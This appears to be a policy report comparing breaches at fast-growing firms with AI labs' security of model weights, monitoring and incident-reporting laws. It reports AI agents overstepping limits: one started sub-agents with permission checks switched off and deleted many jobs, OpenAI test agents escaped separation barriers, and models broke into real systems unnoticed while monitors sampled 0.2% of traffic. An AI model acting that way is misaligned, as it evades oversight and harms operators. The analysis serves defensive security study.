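Moore, Christin and Szurdi published a larger study in 2018, *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure*. It covered 80 exchanges up to March 2015, of which 38 had closed and 25 had suffered a breach (26 in one passage). This study used quarterly measurements, and the correlation between volume and breaches was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. That makes the first study's finding much less secure but doesn't refute it, because the first study averaged volume over an exchange's whole life and allowed for its age.

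In the follow-up, the odds of an exchange closing were about 13 times higher in a quarter when it had a breach. Part of this increase comes from counting theft by an exchange's own operators as a breach, since operators who steal the money have a strong reason to shut the exchange.

The claim about booms concerns growth, which trading volume doesn't measure, so the nearest evidence is the timing of the breaches. An exchange's risk of being breached within a year peaked at around 30% in late 2013 and early 2014, when the price of a bitcoin first passed $1,000. The growing number of exchanges can't explain the peak, because this is a rate per exchange. Either new exchanges were more careless or the coins had become more worth stealing, and the second explanation resembles the heavy-attack reading of AI companies' incidents. But the study recorded only 27 breaches with usable dates in over four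 years, so the peak could be partly due to chance.

### The five cases beside today's AI companies

The older figures for value per employee are rough and ignore inflation.

| Case | Growth | Value per employee | What failed | What forced a change | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | About 10% a year by then | $7 million | Flaws in products | Worms and customers' distrust | In Windows, mostly; not in hosted email |
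| Twitter, 2009 | Visitors up 14-fold in a year | Over $10 million | Weak passwords with great power | FTC order | No |
| Uber, 2014–16 | Bookings up sevenfold in two years | $5–10 million | Keys on GitHub, one of them all-powerful | FTC, states and prosecutors | Partly |
| Bitcoin exchanges, 2010–15 | Price from cents to over $1,000 | Unknown | Stolen keys, lost data, dishonest operators | Thefts and closures | Unclear |
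| Zoom, 2020 | Use up 30-fold in four months | About $15 million | False encryption claims | Publicity and the FTC | Encryption did; the rest is not public |
| AI companies, 2023–26 | Anthropic's half-year revenue up almost 14-fold in a year | $280 million at Anthropic, $58 million at Fireworks | Credentials, access checks, suppliers | Incidents, customers and researchers | Too early |

The failures at Twitter and Uber closely match those at AI companies. At Twitter and Uber, an intruder got a valid password or key that gave access to more than its holder needed. Fireworks' internal credentials also gave too much access in 2026, and OpenAI's staff had complained for years that too many people could see too much code.

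Companies also tended to reform their security after outside pressure, though Anthropic's push to harden its security in April 2026 may have been more a response to its own model's hacking ability.

Zoom's use rose more steeply than Anthropic's revenue, so AI companies haven't outgrown every earlier company. They stand out more for their value per employee, which at Anthropic is at least 15 times as high as at any of the earlier companies, though much of that gap reflects investors' hopes.

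Their dependence on shared suppliers matters more. In 2014 and 2016 intruders got into Uber's cloud storage, which Amazon ran, through Uber's mistakes, not Amazon's. In 2026 Uber, Cursor and Notion all lost data through one supplier. Shared suppliers also weaken the remedy that regulators used before, because an FTC order binds only one company. A strict order against Cursor would not have fixed the credentials at Fireworks.

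Bitcoin theft is the closest precedent for the theft of AI access, because thieves can quickly turn either into money. But the owner of a stolen AI key can cancel it within minutes of noticing, whereas nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment. A stolen key is therefore worth less to a thief, and its owner has a strong reason to monitor its use. Stolen model weights are more like stolen bitcoins, because their owner cannot cancel them.

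The exchanges and the six frontier labs had similar rates of recorded breaches. The exchanges had 27 breaches in 547 exchange-quarters, or about 0.2 per exchange per year. The labs had four in about 23 firm-years, or 0.17 per lab per year, with a 95% range of roughly 0.05 to 0.45. Both rates are dozens of times the rate among listed companies in Kamiya and colleagues' study, although that study counted a narrower set of attacks. Similar rates don't imply similar harm, because an exchange breach by definition cost customers money and none of the four lab breaches is known to have done so.

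### Whether booms cause breaches

Microsoft, Twitter, Uber and Zoom appear in comparisons like this one because they had security failures. Companies that grew quickly without one rarely attract retrospectives. Even if only one booming company in 50 had a serious failure, a writer could easily find four examples, so these examples can show how fast-growing companies fail but not how often.

Google is a possible counterexample. Its revenue rose from under $100 million in 2001 to about $6 billion in 2005, and no large theft of its users' data from those years has become public. Breach counts from that period are especially incomplete, though, because most states had no notification law until 2005 or later.

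The exchanges are a fairer sample because the researchers included every one that reported its trades to a particular data service. About two-thirds had no recorded breach. Only Kraken advertised all four protections the researchers looked for, which were two-factor login, offline storage of coins, rewards for reporting flaws and regular security audits. It had no recorded breach, but it had been trading for little more than a year. Bitfinex also advertised audits and had no recorded breach as of March 2015, but it lost $68 million to hackers in August 2016.

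Overall, three of the 13 exchanges that advertised audits (23%) had a recorded breach, compared with 18 of the 51 that apparently had no audits (35%). In groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. Two-factor login didn't distinguish breached exchanges from the others either. In 15 of the 20 cases where the researchers could compare the dates, the exchange had offered it before the breach. Two-factor login protects a customer's account if the password is stolen, but it does little if a thief takes the exchange's own keys.

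Kamiya and colleagues measured growth directly and found slightly fewer recorded attacks at listed firms with faster sales growth. A proper test would select every company whose revenue had grown, say, tenfold in two years, before looking at breaches, and then compare those companies with similar but slower-growing ones. No such study seems to exist. Without one, the old cases give little reason to think that growth itself makes AI companies insecure, although they show that ordinary mistakes with keys can persist while a company booms.

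### Whether sectors mature after shocks

The optimistic reading is that an industry has a few bad years, learns from them and becomes more stable. Windows, Zoom's encryption and Uber's faster reporting all support this. At first sight, a third study of cryptocurrency exchanges does too. In *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)*, Mukherjee and Moore examined 822 exchanges up to 2022 and estimated a median life of nearly seven years, compared with a little over two in the 2018 study. They recorded a breach at only 32 exchanges, or 4%, compared with nearly a third in the earlier sample.

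The fall in breaches is probably much smaller than it looks. Mukherjee and Moore took their breaches from existing lists that ended in 2021, and their sample includes hundreds of obscure exchanges whose thefts may not appear on any list. The increase in how long exchanges survive is better established, though the researchers lacked a reliable starting date for about a third of them. But an exchange can survive without being secure. Bybit, one of the largest exchanges, covered its losses and stayed open after thieves took about $1.5 billion from it in February 2025. The thieves had compromised a developer at the company that supplied its wallet software.

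A sector's security can also improve without any company learning much, if the careless ones go out of business. That may have happened among the early exchanges, 15 of which suffered a breach and later closed. It is less likely among AI suppliers, because a theft of customers' data seldom bankrupts the company that held it, and the customers bear much of the cost of replacing their keys and notifying the people affected.

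Twitter and Microsoft are the clearest evidence that reforms don't always last. The most durable improvements were ones outsiders could check, such as the security of Windows and the encryption in Zoom's app. Twitter's internal access rules depended on private audits. After the Uber case, one FTC commissioner agreed that such audits should be public, according to EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Approves Settlement with Uber* (2018). Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because a company can't easily let a protection lapse unnoticed when researchers test it every week.

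AI companies mostly sell hosted services, which outsiders can check only to a limited extent, as with Microsoft's email. Sending marked prompts, as Dragos did, is one of the few ways around that limit. OpenRouter plans to run such tests continuously, which would put AI companies under the kind of steady pressure that Windows has had.

It will take a long time to find out whether the AI companies' reforms last. Twitter's relapse came nine years after its order became final, and Microsoft's came 21 years after Gates's memo. Anthropic and OpenAI began their reforms only in 2026.

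## What the record says about frontier labs' security claims

Outsiders can't inspect most of a frontier lab's systems, so they rely on what the lab tells them. Labs promise to protect their model weights against certain attackers. After an incident, they often say they found no evidence that anyone accessed anything important. Some also publish reports assessing their own risks. The breach record provides much better evidence for checking some of these claims than others.

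### What would prove each claim wrong

| Claim | Incident that would refute it | Closest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are safe from named attackers | A theft by one of those attackers | Contractors used Mythos Preview without permission but didn't get its weights |
| No evidence of access | A later discovery of access | Fireworks added to its list of stolen data a month later |
| The lab's own risk report is accurate | A gap that existed when the lab published it | Anthropic's February 2026 report missed one |

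Labs' promises to protect model weights are the hardest of their security claims to refute, because an outsider would have to learn both that a theft happened and who did it. A lab that promises only to stop criminals has kept its promise even if a foreign intelligence service takes the weights. This gives a lab that doesn't know who stole its weights a reason to blame a state.

The value of a "no evidence" statement depends on the company's logs. Suppose there is at first a 30% chance that an intruder reached customer data, and the logs would reveal such access 90% of the time. If investigators find nothing, the chance falls to:

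(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

If the logs would show it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to just 23%. The company could truthfully publish the same sentence in either case, and it rarely describes its logs.

A case from Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, shows a better way to word such findings. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging the employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but says it can't confirm this because it has no record.

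### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, proposed a scale for comparing promises about the security of model weights. Each level is named for the strongest attacker that a system at that level should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
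| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber powers in their routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top cyber powers in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

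RAND recommends protective measures for each level, but it defines the levels by the attackers a company must be able to stop, so a company could buy every recommended product and still not reach a given level. RAND thought that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### What the labs promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the enhanced safeguards it calls "ASL-3". The first of Anthropic's two *Risk Reports* (2026), published in February, lists the attackers these safeguards aren't meant to stop: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

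A footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. The term includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions would qualify. Since RAND's SL3 includes insiders, Anthropic's promise falls somewhere between SL2 and SL3.

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's security promise was broader and explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the change minor, but it is hard to see it that way because the known leaks of weights from Meta and Mistral came from people who had received them legitimately. Eight days after the change, Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections into effect for the first time, with its Claude Opus 4 model, and warned that they would "almost certainly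 not be perfect" (Anthropic).

Anthropic's policy also recommends roughly SL4 protection across the industry once AI can dramatically speed up AI research. The company says it can't commit to this alone, because if careful labs paused to meet the standard, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, it said it had reached that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under its recommendation, the industry should therefore already have roughly SL4 security, but Anthropic promises less than SL3.

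METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies as of December 2025. Eleven of the policies cover the security of model weights. The table uses these versions for every lab except Anthropic, and some have probably changed since.

| Lab | What it says about weights | Attackers left out | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection against most non-state attackers | States that target it, the best-resourced groups, insiders with access | Between SL2 and SL3 |
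| OpenAI | Security controls for models with "High" capability | It names none | Can't be placed |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels that rise with a model's abilities | At the lowest level, gangs, insiders and states | SL2 for weapons and hacking, SL3 or SL4 for automating AI research |
| Meta | Restricted access and protection against hacking | It names none | Can't be placed |
| xAI | Enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker | States | Up to SL3 against outsiders |

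DeepSeek has no policy in METR's comparison, and it publishes the weights of its main models anyway. Meta promised to protect the most dangerous models only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, a limit that would make the promise very hard to break.

Anthropic's long list of exclusions makes it look worse than OpenAI or Meta, but only because Anthropic says what it can't do. According to rud.is, the August report says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown attacks. Anthropic can't know much about its rivals' defences, but it has no obvious reason to understate its own.

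### What Anthropic's risk reports reveal

Both reports list the same ten controls on model weights, including a second employee's approval for access, hardware keys for logging in, separate networks, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations even if the credentials are valid. That last rule might have stopped the intruder who copied Cursor's agent traces.

Another control limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The February report describes the weights as several terabytes in size. Suppose they take up 2 terabytes, or 16 million megabits, and a thief can send out 10 megabits a second without setting off an alarm:

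16,000,000 ÷ 10 = 1,600,000 seconds, or about 18.5 days

The control works only if somebody is watching for theft. It gives the security team more than two weeks to notice, or less than five days if the thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, which somewhat reduces the model's quality.

The February report withheld an entire appendix and part of the description of the two-person rule, both for public safety. In August, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, and rud.is notes that the report doesn't identify which six. Readers can't tell whether a caveat concerns one old server or half the company, though there are good reasons not to publish a list of weak points.

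The August report is more open about gaps in monitoring. Anthropic's coverage of its own staff's AI agents is incomplete, and there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The security-testing incidents behind the report's higher risk rating happened in traffic of which a monitor checked only 0.2%, according to rud.is. If the monitor picks requests at random, the chance that it looks at even one of 100 requests in an incident is:

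1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%

The monitor would then still have to recognise the problem.

Anthropic's February report rated the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low". In August, Anthropic also had to correct that rating to "low" because it had overlooked outside contractors who were using models without the usual filters. The Next Web adds that many of the vendors employing those contractors couldn't have screened out even fairly unsophisticated malicious applicants. Before April 2026, someone planning misuse could probably have got a job at one of them.

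This gap concerned misuse of a model, not theft of its weights. It still shows that a company assessing itself honestly can overlook something important, even a whole part of its business.

Anthropic also asked an instance of its Mythos 5 model, which had access to internal documents and Slack channels, to review a draft of one section. The review described the section as largely faithful but more reassuring than the full record supported, and criticised Anthropic for redacting an informative incident entirely. Because Anthropic trained the reviewer, the review is no substitute for an outside audit, but Anthropic's decision to publish the criticisms suggests it wasn't only looking for praise.

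In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) was moderately reassured, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He was less impressed by the argument that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, since Anthropic had failed to notice its models breaking into real systems during tests. The report is good evidence that Anthropic will admit problems, but rather poor evidence that it finds them promptly.

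According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. The other labs publish safety assessments with their models, but these deal mainly with what the models can do. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion was very detailed but covered a single incident. Comparing labs by the gaps they admit would therefore be biased against the one that admits the most.

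### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 yes-or-no indicators to check what each company had published by the end of 2024 about its compliance. Three of the indicators concerned weights: security practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

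Model weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic described an insider programme. A few months later, it excluded most insiders with access from its security promise.

The study's results section gives the average as 22.9%, which is inconsistent with its other results. Only five companies scored above zero and none met all three indicators, so the average can be at most 10 out of 48, or 20.8%. If Google and Amazon met one indicator each, the total is 8 out of 48, which matches the 17% in the abstract.

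A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public documentation, not that a company's weights were unprotected. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and some, such as Palantir and Salesforce, mostly don't train frontier models. The researchers also ignored press reports and leaks, so a company that described its security very well could have had its weights stolen and still kept its points.

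Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about weight security could help attackers, but they note that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more without much danger. Their study shows how little outsiders could check in 2024. It is a poor guide to how well the labs protect weights now, because it stops before any of the 2025 policies.

### Do ordinary incidents predict weak protection of weights?

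One could argue that small incidents show how a whole company handles security, so a lab that leaves a folder of drafts open probably guards its model weights badly too. The same managers decide how much delay to accept for security, the same staff choose and check suppliers, and the same monitoring team has to notice an intruder.

Labs can reply that model weights sit behind separate controls. A marketing employee can publish a draft by mistake, but can't publish weights they have no access to. A lab can reasonably be relaxed about its website and strict about the few clusters that hold the weights.

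Splitting a theft by an outsider into steps helps to show where the two sides disagree:

chance of theft = chance of getting into the company × chance of getting from there to the weights × chance of copying them out unstopped

Ordinary incidents are mostly evidence of how likely an intruder is to get in. With invented figures of a 50% chance of getting in each year, a 2% chance of then reaching the systems that hold the model weights, and a 25% chance of then taking the weights, the annual chance of theft is 0.25%. If the intruder finds an administrator's credential that also works on the weight systems, the 2% might become 40%, which raises the chance of theft to 5%. The main question is therefore how much the weight systems share with the company's other systems.

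The Mythos case, the intrusion into OpenAI's forum and the Mixpanel theft support the reply only weakly, because nobody is known to have tried to reach the model weights.

The best evidence for the opposite view is that OpenAI's test agents escaped and got through barriers that were supposed to separate its systems. OpenAI has reported no copying of weights.

Protecting weights and monitoring tests also clearly rely on some of the same detection abilities. Centralised monitoring is one of Anthropic's ten controls on weights, and the company's monitoring of tests failed for months. The Office of Representative Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the cases. A thief copying terabytes would leave different traces from a model misbehaving in a test, so the failure is only partial evidence that Anthropic would miss a theft of weights.

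Control of suppliers is a further weak point. According to Anthropic's public description of its safeguards, updated on 23 July 2026, internal evaluations run within the company's own infrastructure, and vendors that host its data or infrastructure must undergo independent security audits (Anthropic, 2026). A week later, Anthropic disclosed a misconfiguration in a test environment that a third party had built. The description may have been accurate, depending on where the tests ran and which vendors it covered, but it would have given readers too much confidence.

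Some of the weaknesses in the breach record probably also affect the security of model weights, mainly through monitoring, suppliers and powerful credentials. The open folders and packaging mistakes are much weaker evidence about how well the weights are protected, so counting all of a lab's incidents equally would exaggerate the danger to them.

### What the absence of a confirmed theft is worth

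No leading closed lab has confirmed a theft of its weights in about 15 firm-years. How much comfort this offers depends on the thief. Criminals usually want money and have to contact the victim or a buyer to get it, so assume that 80% of their thefts would become public. Spies want nobody to know. Assume that a lab would notice 30% of their thefts and disclose 30% of those it noticed, which makes 9%. The formula 3 ÷ (n × d) then gives these upper limits:

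criminals: 3 ÷ (15 × 0.8) = 0.25 thefts per lab per year

spies: 3 ÷ (15 × 0.09) = 2.2 thefts per lab per year

The clean record is consistent with criminals stealing from each lab once every four years, or with spies doing so twice a year. The true rates are probably far lower, but the record provides almost no upper bound on the rate of espionage.

Anthropic's own promise has an even shorter history, about 1.5 firm-years since May 2025, so the upper limit on the rate of theft by criminals is 2.5 a year. To show that criminals steal weights from a lab less than once a century, the four closed labs would need a combined 375 firm-years without such a theft. That would take about 94 years, so better evidence will have to come from tests.

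### Why the future may be worse than the record

The formula assumes a steady rate of theft, and AI is making that assumption doubtful. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, eight months earlier.

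The median cost of an attempt with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. RAND's amateur attacker has a budget of $1,000, enough for five attempts. RAND uses money, staff and time as a rough guide to an attacker's skill, which stops working if someone with little skill can rent a model that does original security research. Defences that stopped every amateur in 2024 might therefore not be enough in 2027.

The simulation had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real lab has a security team, which can use the same models to find the lab's weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI's customers can't simply turn the safeguards off, but an attacker can avoid the safeguards by using a model whose weights are public. One blogger, writing at rud.is, already considers one such model, GLM 5.3, as capable as Mythos 5.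 Even if that is wrong today, public models tend to catch up within months.

The August risk report gives other reasons to expect more attempts to steal model weights. Labs are renting computers from more providers, whose security varies. They are also making it harder to copy a model by training another model on its answers (distillation), which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

Anthropic's published plans don't fully reflect this. In its safety roadmap of May 2026, the company says it may "at some point in the future" become a target of the world's best-resourced attackers (Anthropic, 2026). Five months later, it warned investors in its prospectus that state-sponsored spies already had good reason to want its weights. The roadmap includes work on stopping such attackers, but only as a research goal.

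### Outside testing

The METR employee's three weeks at Anthropic showed that outside tests can find things a lab has missed. METR has also seen material withheld from the public. METR (2026) received the full text of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for its review, and METR had access to five passages missing from the public version for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In November 2026 METR concluded that the August report had understated how much Anthropic's research was speeding up, which shows that an outside reviewer can disagree in public. But these reviews cover the behaviour and abilities of models, and don't test how well the weights are protected.

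Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a report covers models past the research threshold and contains significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, can also demand one, but had not done so for the August report when it came out. Now that Anthropic says it has passed the threshold, the next report should need a review if its redactions are as significant as the six caveats appear to be. However, the policy calls for reviewers with expertise in dangerous AI capabilities, who could still know little about network security.

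A lab could test its security more directly by putting a dummy file the size of its real weights behind the same controls and paying an outside team to steal it. The lab could then publish how far the team got and how long the staff took to notice, without revealing the route. The idea has precedent, since Anthropic's plans from 2024 included fake weights as bait for intruders. If such bait is in place, its results would be better evidence about security than another year without a confirmed theft.

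### What the new AI laws cover

California's SB 53 has required reports of "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if someone dies or is injured as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
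- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports stay confidential, and the public gets an anonymised summary once a year.

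California's law therefore doesn't require a report when someone steals a frontier model's weights, as long as nobody is hurt. It doesn't cover ordinary thefts of customer data either. As far as is known, none of the ten ordinary lab incidents would have required a report. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have required one only if the agents' behaviour met the law's test for deception.

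New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. An earlier version covered theft of weights more broadly, but the amended law largely follows California's definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter on this point because it treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself. Its deadline is five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

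In June 2026, Anthropic proposed federal rules that would close the gap in American law by counting the theft of weights as a critical safety incident (Anthropic, 2026). Until such rules pass, the SEC's rule for listed companies may be the better safeguard, because investors would surely consider such a theft important. But the SEC's rule applies to only some of the labs, and the US attorney general can delay a report on national security grounds, which could easily arise if the thief were a foreign state.

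SB 53 may do more through its rules on what companies say. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased model weights. The law also forbids them from making materially false statements about whether they follow it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic meets this duty with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The compliance framework is therefore the first place for customers to look for a promise with legal force.

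Illinois will go further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could confirm that a lab's two-person rule works as described, which nobody outside the lab can check today. But if they only compare a lab with its own framework, the audits will have the same weakness as SOC 2 and favour labs that promise less. For example, a lab that promises only to stop criminals could pass every year with no defence against spies.
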